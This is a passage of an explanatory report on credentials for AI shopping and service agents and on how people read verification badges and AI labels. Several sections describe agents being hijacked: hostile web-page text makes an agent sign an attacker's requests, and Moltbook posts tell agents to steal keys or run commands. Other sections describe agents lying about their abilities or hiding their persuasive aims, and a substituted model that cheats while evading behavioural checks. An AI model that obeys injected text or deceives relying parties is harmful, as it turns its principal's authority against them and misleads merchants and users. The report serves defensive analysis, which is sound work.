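2. A screen with no AI behind it, for instance in a wallet app, shows Ana these terms. She approves them with her fingerprint, and the app signs both mandates with her private key.
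3. On Wednesday the agent finds one of the three models for $54. Hillside signs the order, which fixes the item and the price.
4. The agent writes two "closed" mandates for exactly this order, including a hash of it, and signs them with its own private key.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to Ana's credential provider, the company that supplies her card details. The provider checks both signatures, the payee, the amount and the dates, then issues a payment token for this order.
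6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to Hillside. Hillside checks the signatures, that the order is the one it signed, and that the shoes are on Ana's list. Its payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order.
7. Hillside and the processor return signed receipts.

Every party has to run these checks in ordinary code, even if it uses an AI model for other parts of the job. The reason, according to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, is that the agent itself is a potential attacker.

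| What changes | Result |
|---|---|
| Somebody raises Ana's limit to $600 | Fails: her signature no longer fits the text |
| The agent tries to pay $75 | Fails: the credential provider sees that it is over the limit |
| The agent tries to pay a different shop | Fails: the payee is not on Ana's list |
| A thief copies the open mandates and uses them from another agent | Fails: the thief lacks the private key that matches the agent's public key |
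| Someone alters the order after the agent signs | Fails: the hash no longer matches |
| The agent tries to pay on Saturday | Fails: the mandates have expired |
| The agent picks the ugliest of the three models | Passes |
| Hillside is a fake shop that will never send the shoes | Passes |

If Ana had given the agent her card number, most of the requests in the first six rows could have gone through. The mandate also limits her loss from the last two to $60. But with the mandate, as with a badge, she still has to judge Hillside's honesty from a name on a screen.

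The protocol still requires some trust. In one version, the key that signs the open mandates belongs to the company that provides the agent, so the shop has to trust that the company asked Ana. The rule against using one mandate for two orders applies to the agent, which an attacker is most likely to control, so it would be safer for the credential provider to keep its own record of used mandates.

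People can also write limits incorrectly. AP2 records this kind of limit as a whole number of cents, so Ana's should be 6000. One example in the documentation gives a limit of 100.50, evidently meaning dollars. Software that made the same mistake would set Ana's limit at 60 cents, and the opposite mistake could let an agent spend 100 times what its principal intended.

### The protocols and their present use

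The IETF, the internet's main standards body, is developing Web Bot Auth, a protocol for signing requests from automated agents. *web-bot-auth*, a blog post, reports that OpenAI signs its Operator agent's requests this way, that Google is experimenting with the protocol, and that Cloudflare, Amazon's cloud service and Vercel can check the signatures. The post also gives 30 April 2026 as the deadline for submitting the specifications for approval. The protocol's first working-group version appeared only on 1 September, according to the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026).

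Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay, both of which Cloudflare helped develop, build on Web Bot Auth. *Securing agentic commerce*, a Cloudflare post by Lohe and Allen, describes what they add. An agent must register with the card network, which publishes the agent's key in its own directory. Each request carries a tag that shows whether the agent is browsing or paying, and a random value used only once, called a nonce. Cloudflare rejects a request if it has recently seen the same nonce, so an eavesdropper cannot reuse a copied request. Visa says its protocol also carries data that helps a shop recognise the customer behind the agent.

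AP2 can run inside the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for connecting shops with shopping agents. UCP's *AP2 Mandates*, dated August 2026, makes AP2 optional, and it works only if both the shop and the agent's platform support it. Loosemore (2026) says in *Know Your Agent*, an August briefing for senior leaders, that agents are starting to pay on their own, but only "at the margins". He notes that traffic to US shops from AI services grew 4,700% in the year to July 2025, from a tiny base, and that most of it came from people researching products.

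Verifiable Credentials, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), are more general because they can carry any claim about an agent that an issuer is willing to sign. A party that wants proof sends the agent a nonce, a number used only once. The agent signs the credential together with the nonce, so an old copy won't work. *AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a test of the agent's current state, such as its workload, because a credential's claims usually stay fixed after issue. Its trials on a blockchain test network took seconds and cost less than a dollar in fees. That seems acceptable for introducing two agents but too slow for every page a shopper's agent opens. At least one company, Indicio, already issues these credentials to agents.

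NIST is at an earlier stage. Its concept paper separates identifying an agent from authorising it, and it also launched a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. In their April survey, Otsuka and colleagues say the concept paper's direction is sound but that it lacks guidance on implementation.

Otsuka and colleagues assessed ten standards and related documents in all, and found only one entry ready for production. It covers WIMSE and SPIFFE, related standards that identify running programs but do not say what they may do. OAuth 2.0, the existing standard for access tokens, handles one step of delegation well. SAML, an older login standard, fails because it assumes a person at a browser. The survey finds five gaps that no standard closes:

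- A credential cannot show that an agent is still pursuing its principal's purpose.
- When one agent delegates to another, which delegates to a third, no deployed protocol can prove which person authorised the last action.
- An operator can run hundreds of copies of an agent on one credential.
- Organisations often cannot see what their agents are doing. Only 24.4% report full visibility of how their agents communicate with each other.
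- Nobody has measured what all this checking would cost across very large numbers of agents.

The survey did not assess Web Bot Auth, AP2 or the card networks' schemes. AP2 helps prove who authorised an action, since Hillside can trace the order to Ana's signature. But the current specification does not cover delegation between agents, so it would not apply if Ana's agent asked a second agent to find a discount and place the order.

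### Who is acting, what they may do, and how well they do it

A credential can provide evidence on three separate questions. Ana's shop may want to know which agent is calling, what she allowed it to do, and how reliably it does its job. The existing schemes answer these unevenly:

| Scheme | Who is acting | What the principal allowed | How reliable the agent is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | Somebody with a key from a given web address | No | No |
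| Visa and Mastercard | An agent registered with the card network | Little beyond whether it is there to browse or pay | No test results, though Visa vets agents before registration |
| AP2 | The agent whose key the mandate names | Yes, in detail | No |
| W3C Verifiable Credentials | If an issuer has checked it | If an issuer has recorded it | If somebody has tested it |

The last column is mostly empty because reliability is much harder to certify. If an agent orders the wrong size one time in 20, all 20 orders still carry valid signatures. An agent can also prove its identity and then lie about its abilities. Xu and colleagues cite a security analysis of A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, in which a malicious agent could win most of the available tasks by exaggerating its abilities, without faking its identity.

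Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, argue that "identity cannot speak to reliability" and propose documenting reliability separately, in a profile. Each profile claims that one set-up of an agent works reliably under specified conditions, namely its degree of autonomy, its setting, the kinds of action it takes and the controls on it. Tests can disprove this claim. The profile also records the evidence, how long it is valid and which changes would void it. The claim covers the whole set-up because the same model is riskier with access to live bank accounts than in a test environment.

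In one example, a bank's agent investigates payments that have gone wrong. Its profile allows it to read and analyse records, draft messages and write internal notes, but not to move money or contact customers. The agent's credential refers to this profile, so a payments platform can see what the agent is allowed to do. When the vendor releases a new version of the model, the bank suspends the profile until it has repeated the tests. A signature would remain valid during the suspension, because the agent's key has not changed.

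The profiles are still a working draft, circulated for comment. They have three levels of assurance. At the first level the institution makes the claim itself, at the second it tests the claim, and at the third an independent assessor repeats the tests. TRUSTe also relied mainly on self-assessment, and its seal ended up more common among untrustworthy sites than among trustworthy ones. Hsu and colleagues label the lower levels self-assurance and acknowledge that companies have an incentive to rate their agents favourably. But it is still undecided who would qualify as an independent assessor.

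### Stolen keys and hijacked agents

A thief with an agent's private key can sign anything that the agent could. Web Bot Auth has no revocation list, so the operator can only remove the key from its web address. Other servers may keep accepting the key until they refresh their stored copy, which lasts a day in one of Meunier and Major's examples. At ten requests a second, a thief could send 864,000 correctly signed requests to one server in that time. Short expiry times on signatures do not prevent this, because the thief can sign new requests.

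Otsuka and colleagues describe two better designs, a protocol that notifies servers as soon as an issuer withdraws access and digital vaults that use a credential on an agent's behalf without handing it over. Narrow mandates also limit the damage from theft. Somebody who stole both Ana's mandates and her agent's key could still only buy shoes from her list at Hillside.

An attacker who gains control of the agent itself, for example with hostile text on a web page, does not need to steal the key. The agent signs the attacker's requests, and every signature is valid. Companies have started to sell behaviour monitoring for this reason. Experian, the credit-checking company, links a verified consumer, their device and their agent, and in October 2026 it added a partner, DataDome, that monitors what the agent does during a visit. Rijo (2026) reports in *Experian's checks on AI shopping agents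 gain DataDome behavior monitoring* that the announcement included no launch customer or availability date. With such monitoring, merchants would again rely on software to recognise suspicious behaviour, a kind of judgement that credentials were supposed to make less necessary.

### Lax issuers

Software can correctly verify a signature even when the issuer checked nothing. Web Bot Auth largely avoids this problem because it offers so few assurances, but Visa offers more. Agents have to pass a vetting process before they receive a key, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* tells merchants that checking the signature ensures that the agent is "authentic, unaltered, and comes from a trustworthy source". The signature supports the first two claims, but the third depends entirely on how well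 Visa vets agents and how quickly it removes bad ones.

Automated checking makes a mistake more serious. Lohe and Allen describe a planned setting that would let all agents registered with Visa or Mastercard past a site's other bot defences. People differ in how much they trust a badge, but every shop that turned on this setting would trust the same agents, so a scammer who obtained one registration could reach all of those shops. The card network could also shut the scammer out of all of them by removing one key, but the removal would take effect only as servers refreshed their copies of the keys.

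An issuer can also be too strict. Otsuka and colleagues warn that blocking every agent without an approved credential favours large organisations, which can handle the paperwork, over hobbyists and small firms that may be just as honest. Some of those left out will keep using their agents in places where nobody monitors the agents.

### Agents that carry no credential

Many agents may never present a credential. Some work inside the user's own browser, so a shop sees the same login and device as it would if the user were clicking. Loosemore warns that a service often can't tell the difference, and advises treating a login as evidence that somebody controls the account, not that a human is using it.

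"Know your agent" checks are named after the know-your-customer rules that banks follow. In Loosemore's version, a service checks who sent the agent, whether that person's permission covers this exact action, and whether the action is within the service's own limits. The rule in his diagram is "No signature, no entry", but it stops only agents that a service can recognise as agents, and a dishonest agent can pass as a human customer.

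Meunier and Major rightly conclude that a server can learn nothing about the sender from a missing signature. Most web requests are unsigned, so a shop that refused them all would turn away nearly all its human customers.

Loosemore's fallback is to limit the action, whoever or whatever is behind it. A service can cap spending, ask the person to confirm anything unusual, issue a receipt and offer a way to undo the result. A shop might accept a $54 order but ask for a fresh confirmation before it sends a $900 order to a new address. The request for confirmation has to reach the person by a route the agent does not control, such as a separate phone, or the agent could approve the order itself.

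### When a passed check becomes a badge again

The browser padlock and Gmail's check mark are awkward precedents for this view. Software decided who got them, yet both appeared on scams.

Agent credentials could go the same way. A shop's server doesn't need a symbol, because it can accept or refuse an order by itself. On a social network, the person reading a message often has to decide whether to trust it. If an agent writes to Ana about a problem with her bank account, the platform may be able to verify the agent's credential, but Ana still has to decide whether to reply. The platform will be tempted to show her a check mark labelled "trusted agent", and Visa already uses those words in its protocol's name.

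A more careful display would show what the software had checked, for instance "This agent acts for First Valley Bank. It may discuss your account but may not ask for payments." Unlike a check mark, this would let Ana notice if the agent asked for money when it wasn't allowed to, but only if she read both sentences in the middle of a conversation about her savings. The platform could enforce the payment rule itself by blocking payment requests from that agent, though a scammer could then ask her to continue the conversation by phone.

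## How people read badges and AI labels

Researchers have mostly used surveys and mock posts to test whether people like Ana understand badges and AI labels, and whether seeing them changes what people do. Many people misunderstand what a badge means, but in most experiments a badge makes little difference to whether they believe a post.

### What people think a blue check means

In January 2023, two months after Twitter first sold the blue check, Xiao and colleagues asked 299 American adults which of nine possible requirements an account had to meet to get a badge.

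| Badge | Thought it required an identity check | Thought it required payment |
|---|---|---|
| Social media in general | 87% | 8% |
| Facebook | 75% | 9% |
| TikTok | 65% | 11% |
| Twitter | 52% | 57% |

Facebook and TikTok required accounts to be authentic at the time, so most participants were right about them, but 52% wrongly thought that Twitter still checked identity.

Some people who knew the badge was for sale still mistakenly thought Twitter checked identity. Xiao and colleagues don't report how many held both beliefs, but of their 299 participants, 154 thought Twitter checked identity and 170 thought it charged for the badge. These add up to 324, so at least 25 people believed both. If the two beliefs were unrelated, the number would be about 88. The mistake is natural because passport offices both charge a fee and check the applicant's identity.

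Twitter's newer check colours confused people even more. Most did not know what the gold check for businesses (80%) or the grey check for government bodies (87%) meant, and only 5% explained the grey check correctly. A year later, someone hijacked the SEC's grey-checked account.

A flaw in the survey is that 88% of participants failed its attention check, which told them to ignore a question and pick a particular answer. Xiao and colleagues kept these participants because their written answers were sensible, and concluded that the instruction was confusing. They also found that failing the check had little to do with what people believed about Twitter.

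Later in 2023, Powers, Gravel and colleagues asked 1,600 American adults to describe either Twitter's or Facebook's verification in their own words (*I can say I'm John Travolta... but I'm not John Travolta*, 2024). Only 25% of those asked about Twitter said verification confirmed identity. People may have learned from the news coverage, but the question format probably explains some of the difference. In Xiao and colleagues' survey, 61% mentioned identity when asked openly what a badge meant, while 87% picked it from a list. People were also slow to notice less publicized changes. Facebook had started selling badges that February, but only 10% of those asked about Facebook mentioned payment.

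Few people in these surveys said that a badge meant honesty or accuracy. About 7% of Xiao and colleagues' participants mentioned trustworthiness or factual reliability, and fewer than 4% did in the later survey. This supports the case for real identity checks, because it suggests that most people already read the badge roughly as Twitter first intended. However, people may react to a badge in ways that don't match what they say it means.

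### Whether a badge makes a post more believable

Vaidya, Votipka and colleagues (2019), in *Does Being Verified Make You More Credible?*, tested this with 748 Americans in 2017 and another 2,041 in 2018. In the larger study, each person saw one invented tweet, such as a restaurant review or a warning about the health risks of coffee. The tweeter's name came with a blue check, the words "Verified account" or nothing. Participants said whether the tweet would change what they did, for instance how much coffee they drank.

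Of the participants who saw either mark, 53.4% said they would act on the tweet, compared with 51.2% of those who saw none. The difference was not statistically significant, and the marks did not affect willingness to share the tweet. Only 1.4% of participants mentioned the mark when explaining their answer. Just 57% could later say whether there had been a mark, which suggests many had not noticed it, but it made no visible difference even among those who had.

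Other experiments had similar results. Edgerly and Vraga found in 2019 that people paid little attention to the badge when judging news organisations on Twitter. In August 2023 Neely and Witkowski, in *Social Media Authentication and Users' Assessments of Health Information*, showed 534 social media users in Florida real posts about vaccines by medical experts, with the blue check either left in or edited out. The check had no significant effect on whether people thought the posts were accurate, would repost them or would follow the author. Politics mattered far more. The odds that a registered Republican would call a post about measles vaccines accurate were about a sixth of a Democrat's.

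The main contrary evidence comes from Geels, Graßl and colleagues (2024), in *Virtual lab coats*. They object that Vaidya and colleagues asked about acting and sharing, which are different from believing, and that failing to find an effect does not prove there is none. In their first experiment, with 525 people in the UK, an identity badge made an inaccurate medical tweet by an unknown author more believable. The result for a household tip was inconclusive.

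Geels and colleagues then explained what the badges meant and asked again. The badge's effect on belief in the medical tweet more than doubled, even though the explanation should have reminded people that a confirmed name doesn't make a claim true. This may be partly because participants who saw no badge now knew that the author lacked one and became suspicious. In a second experiment, with 590 people, the effects were less predictable at first, but people again confused identity with credibility after the explanation.

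Geels and colleagues also tested a badge that confirmed the author's medical job. It made both the medical tweet and the household tip more believable, which they call the "virtual lab coat effect". An agent credential could have the same problem if a platform showed it to users. A mark confirming that an agent is allowed to discuss bank accounts might also make its investment tips more convincing.

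### Believing a post and believing an account

These results are easier to reconcile if we separate deciding whether a claim is true from deciding whose account it is. Knowing that whoever posted a coffee warning really is called Mark Shields hardly helps a reader decide whether the warning is true. Someone who complains to their bank on X and gets a reply from an account with the bank's name already trusts the bank, but has to decide whether the account is the bank's.

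Let *q* be how likely the reader thinks it is that the account is genuine, *t* the chance that they would do what the genuine account holder asks, and *u* the chance that they would do the same for someone they knew to be an impostor. Then

chance of doing what the account asks = *qt* + (1 − *q*)*u*

Suppose a customer would do what the bank asks 80% of the time and would never obey an impostor. If a badge raises *q* from 50% to 95%, the chance that the customer complies rises from 40% to 76%. For the coffee warning, *t* and *u* might both be 30%, because a stranger's argument is about as good under a false name. The same rise in *q* would then leave the chance that someone follows the warning at 30%.

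Most of the experiments resemble the coffee warning. Vaidya and colleagues deliberately used invented authors, and say a badge might matter more on accounts people know.

Part of Powers and colleagues' study is closer to the bank example. They showed people contradictory posts from two accounts, one of which was randomly given a badge. In one version, both accounts claimed to be the same town's police department, and one said there was a bomb threat while the other said there was not. Across all the posts, 44% of participants thought the badged account was more likely to be right, 24% chose the other account, and the rest said it could be either. If people had ignored the badge, they would have chosen the two accounts about equally often. They favoured the badged account more in the police version than in one where two different doctors disagreed about coffee.

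Some people use the badge to find an official account. For *Consumer Engagement With Risk Information on Prescription Drug Social Media Pages*, Amoozegar, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 54 Americans as they looked for drug companies' pages on Facebook and Instagram. Some said the blue check helped them recognise the official page, but participants disagreed about whether it made them trust the information on it. They also relied on trademark symbols, logos, and follower and post counts, most of which a scammer can copy or buy.

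It is unclear which age group is most at risk. In these interviews, older Facebook users were more likely to say that verification increased their trust. But in Powers and colleagues' experiment, 52% of people under 30 sided with the badged account, compared with 24% of those over 70.

### Nobody seems to have measured the money

No study since 2023 appears to have measured whether a badge makes people more likely to pay a scammer. That would be the most useful evidence for this debate. The experiments on posts can't replace such a study, because an effect too small for them to detect could still make a badge worth buying for a scammer.

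In the earlier example, one extra victim in 10,000 was more than enough to pay for the badge. If one target in 1,000 would fall for the scam without a badge, an experiment would need about 1.6 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase. Vaidya and colleagues had about 680. Google could run a test that large on Chrome. X or Meta could presumably do so on their own platforms, though they would have to study real messages and reported losses instead of sending people scams.

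The available evidence on payment is indirect. *Modeling Behavioral Signals in Job Scams* (2026) found that people who said they were influenced by social proof, such as signs that others approved of an offer, were not significantly more likely to have paid a job scammer. Urgency and money already spent seemed to matter more. But the participants were university students, who may be used to fake endorsements or reluctant to admit that these worked on them. In *Social Media Impersonation and Verification Badge*, Huang, Gao and Liu (2025) use a theoretical model to show that badges can help impersonators more than the genuine account holder, but a model can't show how often that happens.

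Explaining a badge on another page is unlikely to help much. On one online marketplace that gives sellers badges, fewer than 1% of buyers looked at the detailed ratings on sellers' profiles, according to the American Marketing Association's *When a trust badge changes what sellers do* (2026). The marketplace had more success when it put better information in the badge itself.

### What an AI label changes

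In the best-known early study of AI disclosure, Luo and colleagues found in 2019 that telling customers they were dealing with an AI cut purchases by over 79%, according to *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026). At that rate, an honest company that would make 100 sales with an undisclosed agent would make fewer than 21 if it disclosed the agent, so it has a strong reason to resist a disclosure rule.

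Recent experiments with chatbots have found much less. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a government policy (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026). Some saw no notice, some saw a prominent AI label, and the rest saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including one to hide that it was trying to persuade them.

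| Notice | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made practically no difference, although 98% of the people who saw it remembered it. Nearly everyone in the group without a label already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label added no new information. The instructions, which did add new information, halved the effect.

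*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result with 2,610 people and an AI that flattered its users. A basic AI label did not change how people saw the system. Explicit warnings about flattery made them trust it slightly less, but did little to stop its advice from influencing them. In a shopping experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), "Sponsored" labels also did little to protect people from a chatbot's sales talk. The researchers suspect that shoppers noticed which products were sponsored without realising that the chatbot was arguing for them.

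AI labels have more effect when people are unsure who or what made something. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which disclosing the use of AI reduced trust. It also describes the "Replicant Effect", in which people trust AI-written text less when they believe they are seeing a mixture of human and AI writing. Results for written content vary, however. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that labels lowered accuracy ratings but had few wider effects, and it cites earlier experiments that found no significant loss of credibility or quality.

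This could also explain part of the gap between Luo and colleagues' result and the recent ones. If customers in 2019 mostly assumed they were talking to a person, the disclosure gave them new information. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also required participants to exchange at least two rounds of messages, so their study couldn't count people who would have left on seeing the label. On a social network, where an agent can pass as human, an AI label might therefore matter more than in a chat window. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say their results do not cover labels on content in feeds.

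Disclosing a chatbot's purpose looks more promising, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that it relies on what the operator reports. They want such statements to be binding and open to audit, but a scammer would lie. Disclosure can also hurt honest campaigns, since people who saw the chatbot's instructions thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it.

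### What a label does to unlabelled posts

In 2020 the psychologist Gordon Pennycook and colleagues described the implied truth effect, in which warnings on some false headlines make people more likely to believe headlines without warnings. Readers may assume somebody has checked the unmarked headlines and found nothing wrong, when nobody has.

When fact-checkers mark some false headlines, it is reasonable to believe the unmarked ones somewhat more. If 50 of 100 headlines are false and fact-checkers mark 20 of those, 30 of the remaining 80 are false, or 37.5% instead of 50%. But it is a mistake to assume that all 80 passed a check.

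An AI label gives readers less reason to put extra trust in unlabelled pictures, because it describes how someone made a picture, not whether the picture's message is true. Suppose 20 of 100 pictures come from AI, and half of the AI pictures and half of the others are misleading. After a platform labels all 20, half of the 80 unlabelled pictures are still misleading. A reader who takes the label to mean "false" will trust those 80 more for no good reason.

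*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of AI labels on images, found this kind of spillover. The labels made people more susceptible to misleading images created without AI and less willing to believe true claims illustrated with AI images. The researchers suggest the implied truth effect and a misreading of the label as possible explanations for the greater susceptibility. Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover when they tested AI labels on headlines, so the effect may depend on the type of content.

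These studies looked at content, not accounts. If the same thing happened with agents, people would trust unlabelled accounts too much, which would add to the advantage that agents that don't declare themselves gain when honest ones do.

### When people get used to labels

Habituation means that people respond less to something the more often they encounter it. It could undermine AI notices in particular, because under a law that covers most chatbots, people will see the same notice many times a day. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested their disclosure of the chatbot's instructions in only one conversation per person, and they warn that even this disclosure might lose its effect with repetition.

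In Vaidya and colleagues' experiment, 63% of people who saw the words "Verified account" remembered them, compared with 53% of those who saw the familiar check mark. The researchers think the words stood out partly because they were new. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's study, 29.5% of the people who saw no AI label later remembered seeing one, perhaps because they had come to expect it.

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) found that a label can affect how people process a face as soon as they see it, before they have fully evaluated it. It recommends using labels only when they provide useful information. This recommendation is hard to reconcile with a rule requiring a notice in nearly every conversation with software. Regulators could still save the more prominent reminders for riskier moments, such as a request for money.

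Familiarity may be more dangerous with badges than with warnings, because people stop noticing a familiar warning but may keep relying on a familiar badge without asking what was checked. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written course materials that experts had checked, found that students used the "verified" label as a substitute for checking the materials themselves. They trusted it because they knew the person who had checked the materials from their tutorials. The researchers warn that students could keep trusting the label after the checks had become cursory, for example if the amount of material grew faster than the time available to check it. They recommend recording who checked what, and when.

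## What changes when the account holder is software

Most of the evidence on how badges fail comes from accounts held by people. AI agents differ from people because their operators can copy or change them in seconds, outsiders can mislead them with a few lines of text, and they have nothing of their own to lose. But an operator can record what an agent does, block some of its actions and switch it off, which no platform can do to a person. Agents also read badges, and researchers have begun to test whether badges sway them.

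### One credential, many copies

A con artist can hold only so many conversations a day, but an operator can run as many copies of an agent as it can afford. Otsuka and colleagues say that enforcing a limit of one running copy per credential requires tying the credential to particular hardware. Inside companies, software identities already outnumber human ones by 144 to 1, according to an analysis of 27 million software identities that Otsuka and colleagues cite.

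An issuer that makes few mistakes can still let in many scams, because a scammer can copy an agent. Suppose the issuer gives credentials to 100 operators, one of whom is a scammer. If each runs a single agent, 1% of the agents with a valid credential are scams. If the scammer runs 1,000 copies and the others still run one each, the issuer's error rate is the same, but 1,000 of the 1,099 agents, or 91%, are scams.

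Security researchers call it a Sybil attack when one party poses as many. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that swarms of cloned agents could manipulate markets and evade reputation systems. Limiting the number of copies per credential would help. With a limit of ten, 10 of the 109 agents in the example would be scams, or 9%. But an airline's helpdesk may legitimately need thousands of copies, so the issuer would have to set different limits for different operators.

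Copying has one advantage for the issuer, because revoking a single credential disowns every copy at once. But the copies also share weaknesses. Hsu and colleagues note that when a company builds many agents on one platform, a single compromised tool can affect all of them. On balance, copying makes signal erosion worse unless the credential limits how many copies can use it.

### What "the same agent" means

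An issuer that wants to count copies has to decide what it is certifying. Suppose a travel company's agent gets a credential on Sunday. The company moves the agent to a new AI model on Monday, gives it a payment tool on Tuesday and starts 500 copies on Wednesday. Whether the credential still describes the agent depends on what the credential identified.

Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model, the configured agent, the running instance and the permission a principal has given. The table adds the operator, whom many identity schemes check.

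| What the credential identifies | When it stops applying | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model, meaning the numbers it learned in training | When the developer retrains it | Who is using it, and with what instructions |
| The configured agent, including its instructions and tools | When either changes | How many copies are running |
| The running instance | When that run ends | What the program will do next |
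| The operator | When the agent changes hands | Which of the operator's agents is acting |
| The principal's permission | When it expires or the principal withdraws it | Whether the software does its job well |

A credential for the model would lapse on Monday, and one for the configured agent would lapse by Tuesday. If each running instance needed its own credential, the company would need 500 on Wednesday. A customer's permission to book one flight could remain valid through all three changes, even though different software would now be using it.

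Hsu and colleagues propose reliability profiles that identify the whole deployment: the model version, tools, access rights, hosting, accountable owner and date. The profiles also classify later changes by whether they void the reliability claim, require some new tests or make no difference.

This gives a relying party the most information, but it takes a lot of work. The bank BNY says that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its internal platform. Hsu and colleagues therefore suggest certifying the limits that such a platform enforces and letting each agent's profile refer to them. The drawback is that every profile that depends on the platform's certificate fails if the certificate does.

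Ramil and colleagues combine a fingerprint of the model, a record of the agent's behaviour, a cryptographic key and a delegation from an accountable human. They want to prevent an operator from building a good reputation with one model and then secretly substituting a malicious one.

People and organisations need to know different things about an agent's identity. A fraud victim needs to find the operator or principal, a bank that has tested an agent needs to know that the deployment hasn't changed, and a platform may want to stop one faulty instance without shutting down the rest. People would have to guess which of these a "verified agent" badge covered, much as they had to guess whether the blue check meant identity, importance or honesty.

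### Changes after the check

A fingerprint identifies a model file, but it does not prove that the operator is running that file. Special hardware can help prove this, but Ramil and colleagues leave it out so their system can work on ordinary machines. They instead compare how the agent behaves with how the declared model should behave.

That check should catch a crude substitution but may miss a careful one. A substituted model that cheated in one conversation out of 100 would have about a 60% chance of getting through 50 random checks without cheating. The check could also raise false alarms, because an honest update changes behaviour too. Xu and colleagues, whose system tests an agent's state at the moment of contact, assume that an attacker may make the agent lie about that state.

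People change too, but someone who passed an identity check on Sunday is still the same person on Wednesday. The same may not be true of software, which also makes erosion worse. Honest operators can offset some of this, because their systems can log every change and automatically suspend a credential until somebody has repeated the tests.

### Takeover without a stolen password

A prompt injection is text written to make an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. It can work because a language model receives both its principal's instructions and the web page it is reading as text, and does not always keep them apart. The person who hijacked the SEC's X account first had to gain control of a phone number, whereas an attacker using prompt injection only has to put the right words where an agent will read them. The agent still has its genuine key and valid credential, so the relying party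 sees nothing wrong.

Agents on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, could easily come across such text. For *When Agents Talk* (2026), the security firm 10a Labs studied 228,684 posts from January and February 2026 and classified 18.28% as harmful. Its software judged most of these manipulative, a category that the firm says may be too broad. Explicitly malicious posts, which a security expert also reviewed, made up 1.48% of all posts studied. They included attempts to steal passwords and keys, and instructions to install untrusted add-ons or run commands on the owner's computer.

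At that rate, an agent that read 100 random posts would have about a 77% chance of seeing at least one malicious post. 10a Labs didn't measure how many agents obeyed these posts. But OpenClaw, the software behind many Moltbook agents, could give them access to their owners' files and let them run commands, so a single successful attack could do a lot of damage.

Prompt injection further erodes trust in verification badges. In one respect it is more dangerous than the takeover of a person's account, because one post containing malicious instructions can reach thousands of agents, while a phone scammer has to trick employees one at a time. Narrow mandates limit what a hijacked agent can spend, but they don't stop it from sending messages under a trusted name.

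### Deterrence and control

An agent cannot itself be deterred, so in the earlier test of whether a badge is profitable for a scammer, *r* is what the agent's operator or principal loses when the issuer revokes the credential. That loss is close to zero if they can register another agent. Ramil and colleagues propose requiring owners to put up collateral in advance. Without collateral or a traceable owner, revocation stops the agent but does not deter the people behind it.

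But software is much easier to control than a person. A bank can forbid a clerk to make large transfers, but it can build an agent that cannot make them. Hsu and colleagues want platforms to enforce such limits in software and keep a tamper-proof record of what each session was able to do. A single agent that exceeded its limit would then disprove the platform's claim to enforce it. Logs can also expose careless supervision, such as a manager approving every action without reviewing it.

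These controls could make agent credentials more reliable than badges for people, because an agent can prove its permission at every step, while Twitter checked its badge holders once. But the controls work only if the operator wants to use them or the relying party refuses to deal with agents that lack them. A scammer who runs an agent on their own computer can switch off the logs and remove the limits.

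### People posing as agents

On Moltbook, people could pose as AI agents, whereas platforms had previously worried about bots posing as people. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* explains that anyone could publish a post as an agent by sending the site a simple web request, and could register millions of agents with a short program.

Moltbook had exposed about 1.5 million access tokens, which would have let Wiz's researcher pose as any existing agent. Wiz also found it could edit existing posts, even after Moltbook's first repair, so an attacker could have inserted hostile instructions into posts that agents already trusted. Moltbook fixed the known security holes within about three hours of Wiz's first message.

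*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) tried to estimate how much of the activity on Moltbook came from people. OpenClaw agents typically check the site every few hours, so an agent left alone should post at regular intervals. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average length. A result below 0.5 suggested an autonomous agent, and one above 1 suggested that a person was stepping in. By this measure, 15.3% of the accounts looked autonomous and 54.8% looked human-influenced.

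These figures are rough. A person can schedule a script to post every four hours, which would look autonomous. An agent that posts at regular intervals can also look human, because Moltbook shut down for 44 hours during the study. An agent that posted 20 times, every four hours except for one 44-hour gap, would score about 1.5. Unless Li excluded that gap, the human share is probably too high.

The evidence about particular posts is better. Li traced six phenomena that caused a sensation, including claims of consciousness and an invented religion, and none clearly began with an autonomous agent. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, people staged a famous post in which an agent seemed to urge others to develop a secret language. MIT Technology Review, quoted in Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026), called even bot-written posts "more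 puppetry than autonomy" because people had set up and instructed the bots.

Yet the site's description of itself was persuasive. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), a study of about 185,000 active accounts, still described Moltbook as "exclusively populated by AI agents" in a version revised that October. Some people assumed that an "agent" acted independently, much as people had assumed that an account with a blue check was honest.

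Moltbook tried to keep people out with a puzzle that, according to 10a Labs, agents had to solve before posting. But people could solve it by hand or get a language model to do it. This weakness is hard to fix. An issuer can check someone's face or passport to confirm that they are a person, but it has no comparable way to confirm that nobody is directing a piece of software.

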